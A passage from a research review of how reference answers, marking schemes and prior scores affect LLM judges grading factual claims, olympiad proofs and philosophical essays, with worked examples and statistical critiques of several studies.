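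Roughly 30% of the claims that Wikipedia did not support had support on the web. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model made 27.6 claims per biography, and web search supported 12.0 of them. Wikipedia supported two fifths of that number, or about 4.8, which left about 22.8 claims unsupported. About 7.2 of those had support on the web. The resulting rate is close to the EVOUNA figure, but probably by coincidence, since the EVOUNA figure concerns short answers checked by people and this one concerns claims checked by software.

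A claim can be false despite web support, or true without it. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand against the evidence. Among the claims on which they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The evidence supported the other 35%, but VeriScore had missed that support. These matching errors are in addition to any claims that the source omits. The sample was balanced across VeriScore's verdicts, so the percentages don't describe a typical biography.

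Gaps in a source can also change which model looks better. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, two of the five trained models moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it.

### How far a reference moves a score

Judges of open-ended answers usually give a score on a scale, so a reference can distort the score without causing an outright rejection. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much a reference changes such scores. Five judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two Qwen3 models and a Mistral model) rated 4,781 responses from 1 to 5, once without a reference and once with a reference answer labelled as worth 5.

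Adding the reference changed 35% to 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The average change was 0.4 to 0.8 points, counting unchanged scores as zero. GPT-4o changed about 46% of its scores, compared with at most 25% on the same responses when the researchers reordered the scoring criteria or replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals.

Li and colleagues also tested worse references, which they had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write to deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 or 4, with each model checking the other's work. When judging with one of these references, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to score the response close to the reference's own score, so a reference labelled 3 led to more 3s. References labelled 5 didn't distort the scores this way, and the judges' scores agreed best with human ratings when they used those references.

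Many of the changes caused by a good reference were therefore presumably corrections. This fits the other evidence that references help, but it doesn't show whether they also lower the scores of unusual answers. The researchers didn't separate good responses that resembled the reference from those that took another approach. If one response in fifty was sound but unusual, and each of these lost a point, overall agreement with human raters would hardly change.

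### Scores from an earlier judge

A reference answer and an earlier score influence judges differently, although people call both effects anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a score supposedly from a previous round. The researchers had picked that score at random from below 4, the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

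Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the number. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores barely changed. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The drop was small for code reviews and larger for summaries, factual answers and creative writing. The number may not explain the whole drop, because the same prompt also added the revision label and an attempt count.

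A random low score should lower the grade of a standard essay about as much as that of a novel one, so it wouldn't create a novelty penalty. Developers can also remove it more easily than a reference, because it gives the judge no useful information.

The two effects could still combine. Suppose a reference-guided judge gives the friend argument a 5 out of 10, the policy revises the essay, and the next judge sees that score. Even without a reference, the next judge may mark the essay down because the earlier score includes part of the original penalty.

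### Human raters and translations

References can sway human raters too. Someone who doesn't read the original language can rate a machine translation by comparing it with a human one. In 2016, Fomicheva and Specia tested this with several human translations of the same texts and found that raters' scores for the same machine translation depended on which human version they saw. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of translation metrics, describes their work as one of the earliest systematic studies of reference bias and adds that the ranking of translation systems changed with the choice of reference. The size of the effect in human raters is less certain than its direction.

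At a 2019 competition, raters judged translations from German into English against a human reference. A second human translation represented human performance, since the reference couldn't be judged against itself. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) points out that raters may have marked this second translation down for differing from the reference, in which case the machines' apparent parity with humans would be partly due to the grading method.

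Two competent translations of one sentence are much like two sound arguments for one conclusion. Either translation could have been the reference, and the one not chosen was at a disadvantage. But a rater has more to disagree with in a novel argument, because it can differ from the reference in content as well as wording, while a translation has to preserve a fixed meaning.

### From answers to arguments

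None of these percentages is an estimate for philosophical essays. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, restates the method's assumptions that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim counts equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. An encyclopedia entry on free will doesn't, because its arguments conflict with one another, some matter far more than others, and philosophers disagree about what each one supports.

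Judges with an incomplete list of answers made many more false rejections than false acceptances. The direction of these errors seems more likely to carry over to essay grading than their size, because a reference essay is less complete than almost any list of answers.

However, a judge might reject the friend argument less often than the factual results suggest. Columbus and Cleveland can't both be the largest city in Ohio, so a judge that relies on the list has to reject one of them. The friend argument and the standard argument can both be sound, and a judge that takes this into account has no reason to think the reference contradicts the friend argument. But a judge that is unsure about Columbus can check an up-to-date source, while no source can settle whether a real friend makes the woman's life in the machine better.

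Gaps in a reference are also harder to find when the answers are arguments. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, wrote short-answer questions about English and Kiswahili and told their judges to accept only listed synonyms. When many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym, they noticed that some lists were missing valid answers. A Kiswahili speaker also reviewed 138 of the questions and edited 10, mostly to add missing answers. Both checks work because many models, or one fluent speaker, will think of a missing synonym. If a policy produces a new argument once in a thousand attempts and the judge gives it a low score, there is no repeated answer to notice.

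## Do graders accept valid proofs that differ from the reference solution?

Mathematical proofs are the best available test of whether judges penalise unfamiliar reasoning. Most theorems have several valid proofs, so a proof can differ from the reference solution in nearly every line and still deserve full marks. Experts can also check a proof step by step, whichever route it takes. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), people graded over 5,000 proofs written by language models. Two people grading the same proof agreed on whether it was correct 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one had overlooked a mistake. Experts can therefore usually show that a judge was wrong to reject a valid but unusual proof.

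### How a marking scheme can miss a valid proof

Mathematical olympiads usually award each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7. A marking scheme divides the points among checkpoints, which are steps a proof should complete, and lists deductions for particular mistakes. Its writer normally works from an official solution, so the checkpoints tend to follow that solution's steps.

To prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n, a reference solution might factor the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1). The factors are three consecutive integers, so one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the product is a multiple of 6.

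Another proof uses induction, which means showing that a claim holds for n = 1 and that, whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. For n = 1, the expression is 0, which is a multiple of 6. Going from n to n + 1 increases it by

[(n + 1)³ − (n + 1)] − [n³ − n] = 3n(n + 1)

Either n or n + 1 is even, so the increase is 3 times an even number, which is a multiple of 6. The expression starts at a multiple of 6, so it always remains one.

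The marks in the table come from applying an invented marking scheme, based on the factoring proof, as literally as possible. The unfinished proof factors the expression and shows that it is even, but includes nothing about divisibility by 3.

| Checkpoint | Points | Factoring proof | Unfinished factoring proof | Induction proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors the expression into (n − 1)n(n + 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
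| Shows that one of the three factors is a multiple of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows that at least one of the three factors is even | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concludes that the product is a multiple of 6 because 2 and 3 have no common factor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The induction proof is complete but gets 2 points, while the unfinished proof gets 4. A sensible grader would ask what each checkpoint is for. The 3 in 3n(n + 1) serves the same purpose as the multiple of 3 among the factors, and a grader who also matched the other steps by purpose would give the induction proof all 7 points.

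Matching steps takes some care, because the scheme omits the check at n = 1, the part of an induction proof most likely to go wrong. Without that check, the same reasoning would show that n³ − n + 1 is always a multiple of 6, since it grows by the same amounts as n³ − n. But it equals 1 when n = 1. A grader who only looked for equivalents of the listed checkpoints might give full marks to an induction proof that skipped this check.

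A grading scheme can cover several proofs if its writer knows about them. One grading scheme for a 2025 olympiad problem about polynomials gives full credit for either of two proofs of a lemma, and the reference solution contains both.

### Judges with and without the reference

That polynomial scheme comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of how references affect judges of proofs. The study uses 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one proof per problem, 435 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro also used the reference solutions to write a marking scheme for each problem.

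Experts with backgrounds in competitions then scored the proofs from 0 to 7. They could see the reference solution and the scheme, but had instructions to credit valid alternatives. For 41% of the proofs, two experts scored the same proof, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Next, six models judged the same proofs with the reference solution, the marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows each judge's average error in points and, in brackets, how far its scores were above or below the experts' on average.

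| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 (+0.92) | 1.33 (+0.48) | 1.07 (−0.38) | 0.96 (−0.01) |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 (+1.03) | 1.40 (+0.80) | 1.02 (−0.18) | 1.06 (+0.30) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 (+1.50) | 1.91 (+1.29) | 1.14 (+0.15) | 1.34 (+0.63) |
| o4-mini | 1.91 (+1.57) | 1.50 (+0.95) | 1.23 (+0.31) | 1.37 (+0.76) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 (+2.58) | 2.74 (+2.45) | 1.30 (+0.42) | 1.36 (+0.73) |
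| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

All six judges were too generous without a reference solution or a marking scheme, and either one made all six more accurate. The marking scheme helped more, probably because it specifies how much each partial result is worth. The final grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five scores from o3 with both documents, which reduced the average error to 0.93.

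The judges had the advantage of using the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly written schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model wrote them. That was still below the 1.33 with only a reference solution, so sharing a scheme with the experts explains only part of the improvement.

### Strong proofs gained points

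The effect of the two documents depended on how good the proof was. Without them, o3 over-scored weak proofs (0 to 2 points from the experts) by 1.7 points on average. Providing them raised its scores for strong proofs (5 to 7 points from the experts) by 0.8 points. With neither document, o3 gave full marks to one proof for a problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. With both, it identified a key inequality that fails for some values and gave the proof 1 point.

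The strong proofs didn't lose points, so references don't simply lower the scores of good work. Ma and colleagues suggest that a judge without a reference has trouble telling how much progress a proof has made. This fits o3's grading on problems it couldn't solve itself, where its own proof had scored 2 or less. When it had neither document, it over-scored proofs of these problems by 1.4 points on average.

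However, the average for strong proofs could still hide a novelty penalty. Suppose that 80% of the strong proofs followed the reference and gained 1.2 points, while the other 20% took a different route and lost 0.8. The average change would be

0.8 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8

This matches the gain the researchers found, even though the novelty penalty in this example is 2 points. Their result is good evidence that strong proofs don't lose points in general, but it gives little evidence about whether the unusual ones do.

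The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Given both documents, three judges scored about 0.3 points lower on average when the prompt required them to follow the scheme than when it let them credit equivalent steps. The strict prompt made o3 less accurate, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini more accurate because they had been too generous. Under the strict prompt, the judges probably deducted points from some proofs for gaps and from others for taking a different route, and the averages don't separate these deductions.

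### Why some proofs scored too low

ProofGrader scored 12.2% of the proofs more than a point below the experts' score and 10.8% more than a point above it. The researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of its five runs differed from the experts' score by two points or more. They describe three common reasons for scoring proofs too low, with an example of each.

In the first example, DeepSeek-R1 began with incorrect equations, started again and reached a valid proof. The experts graded the final argument, while ProofGrader also penalised the false start. Another of DeepSeek-R1's proofs made real progress but ended with a wrong formula, and ProofGrader deducted points twice for the same mistake. In the last example, o3 used coordinates in a geometry proof and mislabelled a point. ProofGrader treated everything that depended on that point as unproven, although the approach was valid.

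Ma and colleagues don't attribute any of these low scores to a departure from the reference. The mislabelled point is enough to explain the coordinate proof's score, though that proof is perhaps the most likely to have been penalized for differing from the reference. Official solutions to geometry problems often avoid coordinates, and a judge that can't match a proof to the scheme might require more justification.

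Some bad proofs did benefit from resembling the scheme. ProofGrader overrated proofs that had the expected sections and lemmas but depended on a false central claim. An answer that recites the standard argument about the experience machine would benefit in the same way.

The experts who reviewed the marking schemes found that partial credit usually followed the official solution, which is a problem for proofs that take another route. For one 2024 olympiad problem, the model-written scheme gave points for steps in the official solution, whereas the competition's own scheme gave points for how strong a bound the student had proved. A student who proved a weaker bound by another method would earn some points under the competition's scheme but perhaps none under the model's. This may affect unfinished proofs more than complete ones, because a grader can accept a complete proof without matching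 its steps to the official solution.

ProofGrader also did well at choosing among proofs. In a separate test, it picked one of 16 proofs that o3 had written for each of 29 problems. The experts gave its picks an average of 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible picks and 2.48 for those of a judge that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. But a penalty on novel proofs would barely show up in this test. If a standard proof and an unusual one both deserve 7 points, always picking the standard one doesn't lower the average here, but in training it would make the model less likely to take the unusual route.

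### Proofs made from the reference

In a later study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that references often raise scores instead of lowering them. They compared a "Full" setting, in which judges had the reference solution and the marking scheme, with a "Blind" setting, in which they had neither. For the main test, they inserted errors, such as logical gaps and misapplied theorems, into reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 proofs and were within a point of each other 85% of the time.

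In the Full setting, where judges had the reference and scheme, 20 judges had average errors ranging from 1.36 to 3.10 points. Fourteen of them were also tested in the Blind setting, where the range was 1.65 to 3.01. Nine of the 14 were more accurate in the Full setting, although two of those nine barely improved. The other five, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, were less accurate.

Thirteen of the 14 judges gave higher scores in the Full setting than in the Blind one, and ten went from scoring below the experts on average to above them. Two of the judges, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, also took part in the ProofGrader study. The table shows how far their average scores were from the experts' in each study.

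| Judge | Model-written proofs, neither document | Model-written proofs, both documents | Altered reference solutions, neither document | Altered reference solutions, both documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.30 | −0.60 | +0.96 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.82 | +0.80 | +3.06 |

With the reference and scheme, both judges gave lower scores in the ProofGrader study and higher scores in the later one. The most likely reason is that the proofs came from different sources. In the ProofGrader study, models had written the proofs from scratch, many of them badly, so the reference helped expose mistakes. In the later study, the proofs were altered copies of the reference, so a judge that compared the two would find that they mostly matched and might overlook the inserted error. Reference anchoring would then have made the scores too high.

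The marking scheme may also have contributed. Ospanov and colleagues think it encourages smaller judges to award most of the points on each line. The two studies also used different problems and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even if resemblance to the reference raises a judge's score, a valid proof that differs from it may not lose points. The 48 proofs don't test this because they all follow the reference's approach.

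The paper also proposes a new grader, MABGrader. A model writes a case for each score from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these cases are, spending more attempts on the scores that look most promising. MABGrader agreed with the experts more than the ProofGrader method did for three of the four judges tested, and equally for the other. But it compares each case with the reference solution, so it might not help a proof that takes another route.

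### Human graders with the solution in view

Reference solutions may also influence human graders. The 13 graders of the Open Proof Corpus had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. They saw the official solution, if there was one, alongside each proof. They labelled the proof correct or incorrect and explained why.

Dekoninck and colleagues used the 90.4% agreement between graders to estimate how often a grader was wrong. If each grader errs with probability p, independently of the other, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

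0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 5%. But graders who have seen the same official solution may not err independently. If both rejected a valid proof because it looked nothing like that solution, their agreement would lower the estimated error rate. Graders could also decline to mark a proof they found too convoluted, which may have kept some unusual proofs out of the collection.

The ProofGrader study has a similar weakness. If its experts gave unusual proofs too few points despite their instructions, a judge that did the same would look accurate.

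Dekoninck and colleagues also tested eight model judges with and without the official solution, on 292 proofs, 36% of which were correct. The solution changed the judges' accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With the solution, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and o3's from 83.1% to 85.9%. o3's small gain is surprising given how much the reference solution helped it in the ProofGrader study. Perhaps a reference helps more with assigning partial credit than with deciding whether a proof is correct.

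The official solution didn't do much harm either, but this test could easily miss a novelty penalty. About 105 of the proofs were correct. If ten of those took an unusual route and the official solution led a judge to reject five of them, the judge's accuracy would fall by 5/292, or 1.7 percentage points, which wouldn't stand out among the other changes.

### What would isolate alternative routes?

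To measure the penalty, researchers would have to record each proof's approach as well as its quality. They could choose problems with at least two known proofs, collect valid and flawed versions of each, and have experts judge which are valid without seeing an official solution. Software could check validity instead for proofs in a formal language such as Lean, although Ma and colleagues considered translation from ordinary mathematical writing into such languages unreliable.

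Judges would then score the proofs using each route in turn as the reference, as suggested earlier for the two arguments about the experience machine. For the theorem about n³ − n, the induction proof would be novel when the factoring proof was the reference, and vice versa.

None of the three studies reports separate main results for valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. The ProofGrader data would be a good starting point because they include expert scores and, where available, several human solutions to a problem, but they probably contain too few good proofs for a precise estimate. Even the strongest models scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30% of the problems, so at most about 130 of the 435 proofs are that good. If a tenth of these differed from the reference solution, there would be 13 to study. If the penalty had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error for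 its average would be 1.96 × 1.5 / √13, or about 0.8 points.

### Where philosophy differs

Even a precise result for proofs would only partly carry over to philosophy. When two mathematicians disagree about a proof, one can usually point to the faulty step and the other will agree that it is faulty. Philosophers often can't settle disagreements this way. If a judge gives the friend argument a low score, it may be just because the judge agrees with the hedonist, and critics can't prove the score wrong the way they could with the induction proof.

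A complete proof settles its theorem, so a grader can give it full marks without comparing it with the official solution. Philosophical arguments seldom settle a question, so a grader has to decide how much progress each one makes, as with an unfinished proof. The model-written marking schemes tied this kind of partial credit too closely to the official solution's route.

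## What have tests in philosophy, ethics and law found?

Nobody seems to have measured the novelty penalty (the extra points a sound novel argument loses because the judge has a reference) on philosophical essays. But researchers have used judges with expert criteria to grade moral arguments, advice on ethical dilemmas and law exams. The results show several ways a good answer can lose points for differing from the reference. In one experiment, good essays for opposite conclusions received almost the same average score, although the design could have hidden a large bias.

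### An encyclopedia as the answer key

A trainer who needed reference answers to hundreds of philosophical questions would have trouble finding a better single source than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Academic philosophers write its entries, which survey the main arguments on a subject and are free to read online.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, built a test from three of its entries, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted arguments from the entries and rewrote each one as explicit premises and a conclusion. Experts then removed about a third of the arguments because the paraphrase was unfaithful, the premises didn't support the conclusion or the conclusion was trivial.

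Sound arguments can drop out at every step. The author of an entry selects from the literature, the model selects from the entry, and the review could remove arguments but didn't add any. Suppose an entry contains half of the sound arguments on a question, and 40% of those remain after extraction and review. The answer key then contains a fifth of the sound arguments, so an argument's absence from it is very weak evidence that the argument is bad.

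An entry may also favor one side. The passage on whether virtue ethics is egoistic attributes one version of the egoism objection to "a simple confusion", and the argument extracted from the passage defends virtue ethics. A judge given this argument as its reference would have the reply but no strong statement of the objection.

### How F1 scores an argument

Kierans and colleagues turned each argument into up to two questions. A forward question gives a model the premises and asks for the conclusion. A backward question gives it the conclusion and asks for the premises. Both normally include the passage from the encyclopedia. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared each claim in the answer with each claim in the reference to find matches.

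Two numbers summarise the matches. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 if everything matches and 0 if nothing does, and when precision and recall differ, it is closer to the lower of the two. The twelve models tested averaged between 0.39 and 0.51.

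A model could get those low scores while finding every conclusion in the reference. On forward questions the reference contains one conclusion, and models often listed three to six. If a model lists four and one matches the reference, precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.40. F1 would be 0.50 with three listed and 0.29 with six.

Answers could also lose points for dividing a claim differently from the reference. One reference conclusion was that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain or loss of pleasure. Models often split this into two conclusions, one about deception and one about promises. Together these cover the reference conclusion, but the judge compared each one with the whole sentence and found no match, so the answer scored 0.

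A conclusion more general than the reference could also fail. In the same example, a model might conclude that an act can be wrong for reasons unrelated to pain or pleasure. This follows from the reference conclusion, and a philosopher might find it more interesting, but the judge might not mark it as a match.

All these answers contain the standard argument, so they didn't lose points for novelty. A novel argument would presumably do worse. Kierans and colleagues illustrate their prompts with an experience machine argument that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. The first two of its three premises restate the standard argument from people's refusal to plug in. The third is that refusing is rational because things like real friendship, knowledge and achievements are valuable in themselves.

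The friend argument supports the same conclusion and also has three premises. Only one of them, that the programme with the real friend is better, resembles anything in the reference. A generous judge might match it with the reference's premise about real friendship, which would make precision, recall and F1 all one third. A stricter judge would give the argument 0.

A low score would be correct in this test because the backward questions ask for premises based on the text, but it would be a false rejection if the question were whether hedonism is true.

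F1 also penalises premises that aren't in the reference answer, even sound ones. An answer that gave all three reference premises plus another sound one would have a precision of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that comparing lists can't show whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises.

The judge's mistakes add to the uncertainty. It agreed moderately with a human rater (Cohen's kappa of 0.52). The researchers chose it by checking its decisions on answers from only two models, so it may be worse at recognising a match in another model's phrasing, although they have no direct evidence of this. No human experts took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

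### Scores that depend on knowing the format

Kierans and colleagues changed the instructions to find out how much of the problem came from the form of the answers. Scores improved most when they told a model how many premises the reference contained. The table shows the F1 scores on backward questions.

| Model | Usual instructions | Told the number of premises | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
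| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

The hint contained no information about ethics, so gains of this size suggest that much of the earlier shortfall came from answers not matching the reference's format. A short explanation of what counts as an argument also raised most models' scores. Asking for only the most likely conclusion was riskier, because a model with one guess gets nothing if the guess doesn't match. It raised GPT-5.1's score on forward questions to 0.667 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.200.

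The researchers also removed the encyclopedia passage from the forward questions, which hardly hurt any model and helped some a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose by 0.13 to 0.27, depending on what else the prompt contained. In prompts that named the ethical theory, removing the passage raised GPT-5.1's score from 0.544 to 0.679. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned these arguments, and that the passage sometimes distracted them by suggesting extra claims.

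If models know the standard arguments this well, a judge may favour them even without a reference. But the evidence for recall is weaker than it looks, because the forward questions still contained the premises, and a good reasoner can often work out a conclusion from its premises without having seen the argument before. Removing the passage from the backward questions would test memory better, since the model would have to come up with the premises itself.

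The test also consisted entirely of reconstructing other people's arguments, so the scores can't show how the judge would treat a model's own sound argument.

### When fidelity to a canon is the goal

Sometimes a trainer wants a model to stay close to a canon. Khan, Thogarrati and Zhang (2026), in *StoicLLM*, trained two small models to answer everyday questions as Stoic philosophers. In the training data, the preferred answer to each question was a passage from Seneca or Epictetus, and the rejected answer came from a small language model. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the grading rubric from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says about Stoicism, and the researchers edited it.

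Three judges scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, for a total between 8 and 40. Six criteria covered doctrine, such as treating virtue as the highest good and wealth or reputation as indifferent. The other two covered voice, rewarding Stoic vocabulary and a resemblance to Seneca, Epictetus or Marcus Aurelius. After training on 300 examples, the better of the two models improved from 27.79 to 30.92. The same model got the highest score, 32.24, without that training but with sample answers in its prompt.

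Marking down departures from the canon makes sense here, because somebody who asks for a Stoic's advice and gets a sound argument for hedonism hasn't received what they asked for. A new argument for a Stoic doctrine could still score well, because the doctrinal criteria describe themes instead of particular arguments. For example, a response could argue that someone upset about missing a party has misjudged what the party was worth. That argument would satisfy the criterion about emotions and false judgments whether or not any ancient Stoic discussed parties.

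The same argument in plain modern English would lose points for voice. If it got full marks on all six doctrinal criteria and the minimum on the other two, it would score 32, about the same as the best model's average. This scoring is fair for an imitation of Seneca but would be strange for an essay on whether Stoicism is true.

The rubric gives an answer 1 point if a theme is "missing or actively contradicted", so an answer that doesn't mention our duties to humanity scores the same on that criterion as one that rejects them. Every model averaged below 2.2 on it, and including sample answers in the prompt barely raised the scores. Khan and colleagues attribute the low scores to a gap in what small models learn before fine-tuning.

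The questions may at least partly explain the low scores for social duty. One of them asks how to manage screen time without feeling left out, and a Stoic answering it well would have little reason to bring up universal justice. The judges used the same eight criteria for all 100 questions and had no way to mark a theme as irrelevant. Khan and colleagues could check by asking a scholar of Stoicism to answer the same questions. If the scholar also scored around 2 for social duty, the questions would be the more likely cause.

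A rubric made from a canon can also miss mistakes. In one of the published sample answers, a trained model supports its advice with a quotation attributed to Lucretius, who was an Epicurean, and no criterion covers the accuracy of quotations. Khan and colleagues say their scores are meant only for comparing training methods and that human experts would have to assess philosophical fidelity.

### Good essays for opposite conclusions

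*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether expert criteria favour one line of reasoning. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, one of 53 people with a doctorate or professional experience related to moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed it. The criteria have weights from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things that a good answer avoids. The experts wrote the criteria from the dilemma, not from a reference answer, so the results are evidence about expert checklists in general.

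Chiu and colleagues ran a stress test on 30 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Six experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for one of the actions, assigned at random. Five other experts then wrote high-quality reasoning for the other action. Each text was about 500 words long, and a judge, GPT-oss-120b, scored it against the dilemma's rubric. Scores differed significantly between the low-, medium- and high-quality texts, so scoring with the rubrics did distinguish levels of quality.

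The first group's high-quality essays averaged 0.53 and the second group's 0.55. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 56% of the time (p = 0.56). Chiu and colleagues conclude that their rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning over another.

A high p-value doesn't show that the difference is zero, though, and 30 dilemmas leave room for a moderate one. The reported t-statistic was −0.59, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.02/0.59, or 0.034. The 95% confidence interval is then

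0.02 ± 2.00 × 0.034, or about −0.05 to 0.09

The second group's essays could really score anywhere from approximately 0.05 lower to 0.09 higher. The range is approximate because the published averages are rounded. An experiment like this would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were almost 0.1. The researchers also compared the groups as if the essays were unrelated, but comparing the two essays on each dilemma would probably have given a more precise estimate.

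The random assignment causes a more serious problem. Suppose every rubric gives an extra 0.2 to essays that argue for the action the rubric's author preferred. The first group would argue for the preferred action in about half of the dilemmas, and the second group in the other half. The table shows the effect with invented scores.

| Dilemmas | First group's essays | Second group's essays |
|---|---|---|
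| 15 where the rubric's author preferred the first group's action | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 15 where the rubric's author preferred the second group's action | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| **Average** | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Every rubric in this example is strongly biased, yet the averages are identical. The test could detect a bias that happened to favour one group of writers, but not a bias in each rubric towards its own author's view. The researchers could still use the existing essays to look for that bias by asking each rubric's author which action they preferred. They could also measure the size of the score gap between the two essays on each dilemma, whichever essay scored higher, and compare it with the gap between two equally good essays for the same action.

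Even without this flaw, the experiment wouldn't measure the novelty penalty, because an essay can reach the opposite conclusion without using an unfamiliar argument. One dilemma is whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has made to show they care. Good essays on either side would probably discuss honesty, the friend's feelings and polite ways to decline, so they might meet many of the same criteria. The two essays on the experience machine, by contrast, reach the same conclusion by different arguments. To test for a novelty penalty, experts would need to write two equally good essays for the same action, one based on considerations the rubric's author hadn't thought of.

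Experts were trying to write high-quality reasoning, yet their essays scored only a little over half of the maximum. Chiu and colleagues describe a scale that starts at 0, but their printed formula can go down to −1. The essays therefore missed about half of the weighted criteria if the description is right, or about a quarter if the formula is. Length must explain some of this, because the average rubric has 23 criteria, which leaves about 22 words for each in a 500-word essay. The judge also makes mistakes, and its F1 score against expert labels was 0.76 in its worst category. Still, it seems that a careful essay by one expert can leave out much of what another expert considers important.

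A smaller set of 150 dilemmas resembles the Stoic test, because its rubrics require reasoning within one ethical theory. Models averaged 65.9 for Kant's deontology and 64.8 for Bentham's utilitarianism, compared with 58.0 for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 for David Gauthier's contractarianism. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the first two may be more common in academic writing. The scores don't show whether the models reasoned less well about the other two theories or the judge was worse at recognising good reasoning about them.

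### Considerations that the experts did not list

Zhu and Lazar, whose reanalysis of MoReBench found that 44% of philosopher-written criteria were too specific, also looked for considerations missing from the experts' rubrics. They had eleven models write rubrics for the dilemmas, using the instructions the experts had received. They then picked the 100 dilemmas on which the experts seemed to have listed the most points that the models had missed, which should have favoured the experts.

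On these dilemmas, the models' rubrics included 5,748 items that the experts had left out and omitted 2,542 that the experts had included. On average, each model added about five items per dilemma and missed about two. The counts are approximate because Zhu and Lazar used a measure of text similarity and a language model to identify the items.

Many of the new items are advice on how to reason, such as presenting both sides fairly or suggesting practical steps, and Zhu and Lazar accept that these may not count as moral considerations. Two categories, practical wisdom and epistemic humility, make up about 59% of the models' additions. Without them, the models' additions still outnumber the experts' by 2,360 to 1,715, but the ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.4. Some of the remaining items are clearly substantive. For example, the models raised deception or manipulation 185 times where the experts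 had not, and the experts raised it 23 times where the models had not.

An answer gets no credit for an unlisted consideration and may lose credit for one under MoReBench's length-corrected score. This score is a model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of its answers in characters. If sound but unlisted considerations made a model's answers 20% longer, its length-corrected score would fall by a sixth.

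How often the unlisted considerations are sound is unknown. Philosophers could rate them individually, as experts have already done with critiques of philosophical positions.

An essay can also leave out a listed consideration that its writer knows about. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the content of the experts' rubrics, but its answers to the same dilemmas scored only 70.9. The coverage figures may be too high, since rubrics from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7%, slightly more than those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, an essay has to select and organise points, and a good one may drop a consideration because it doesn't affect the decision.

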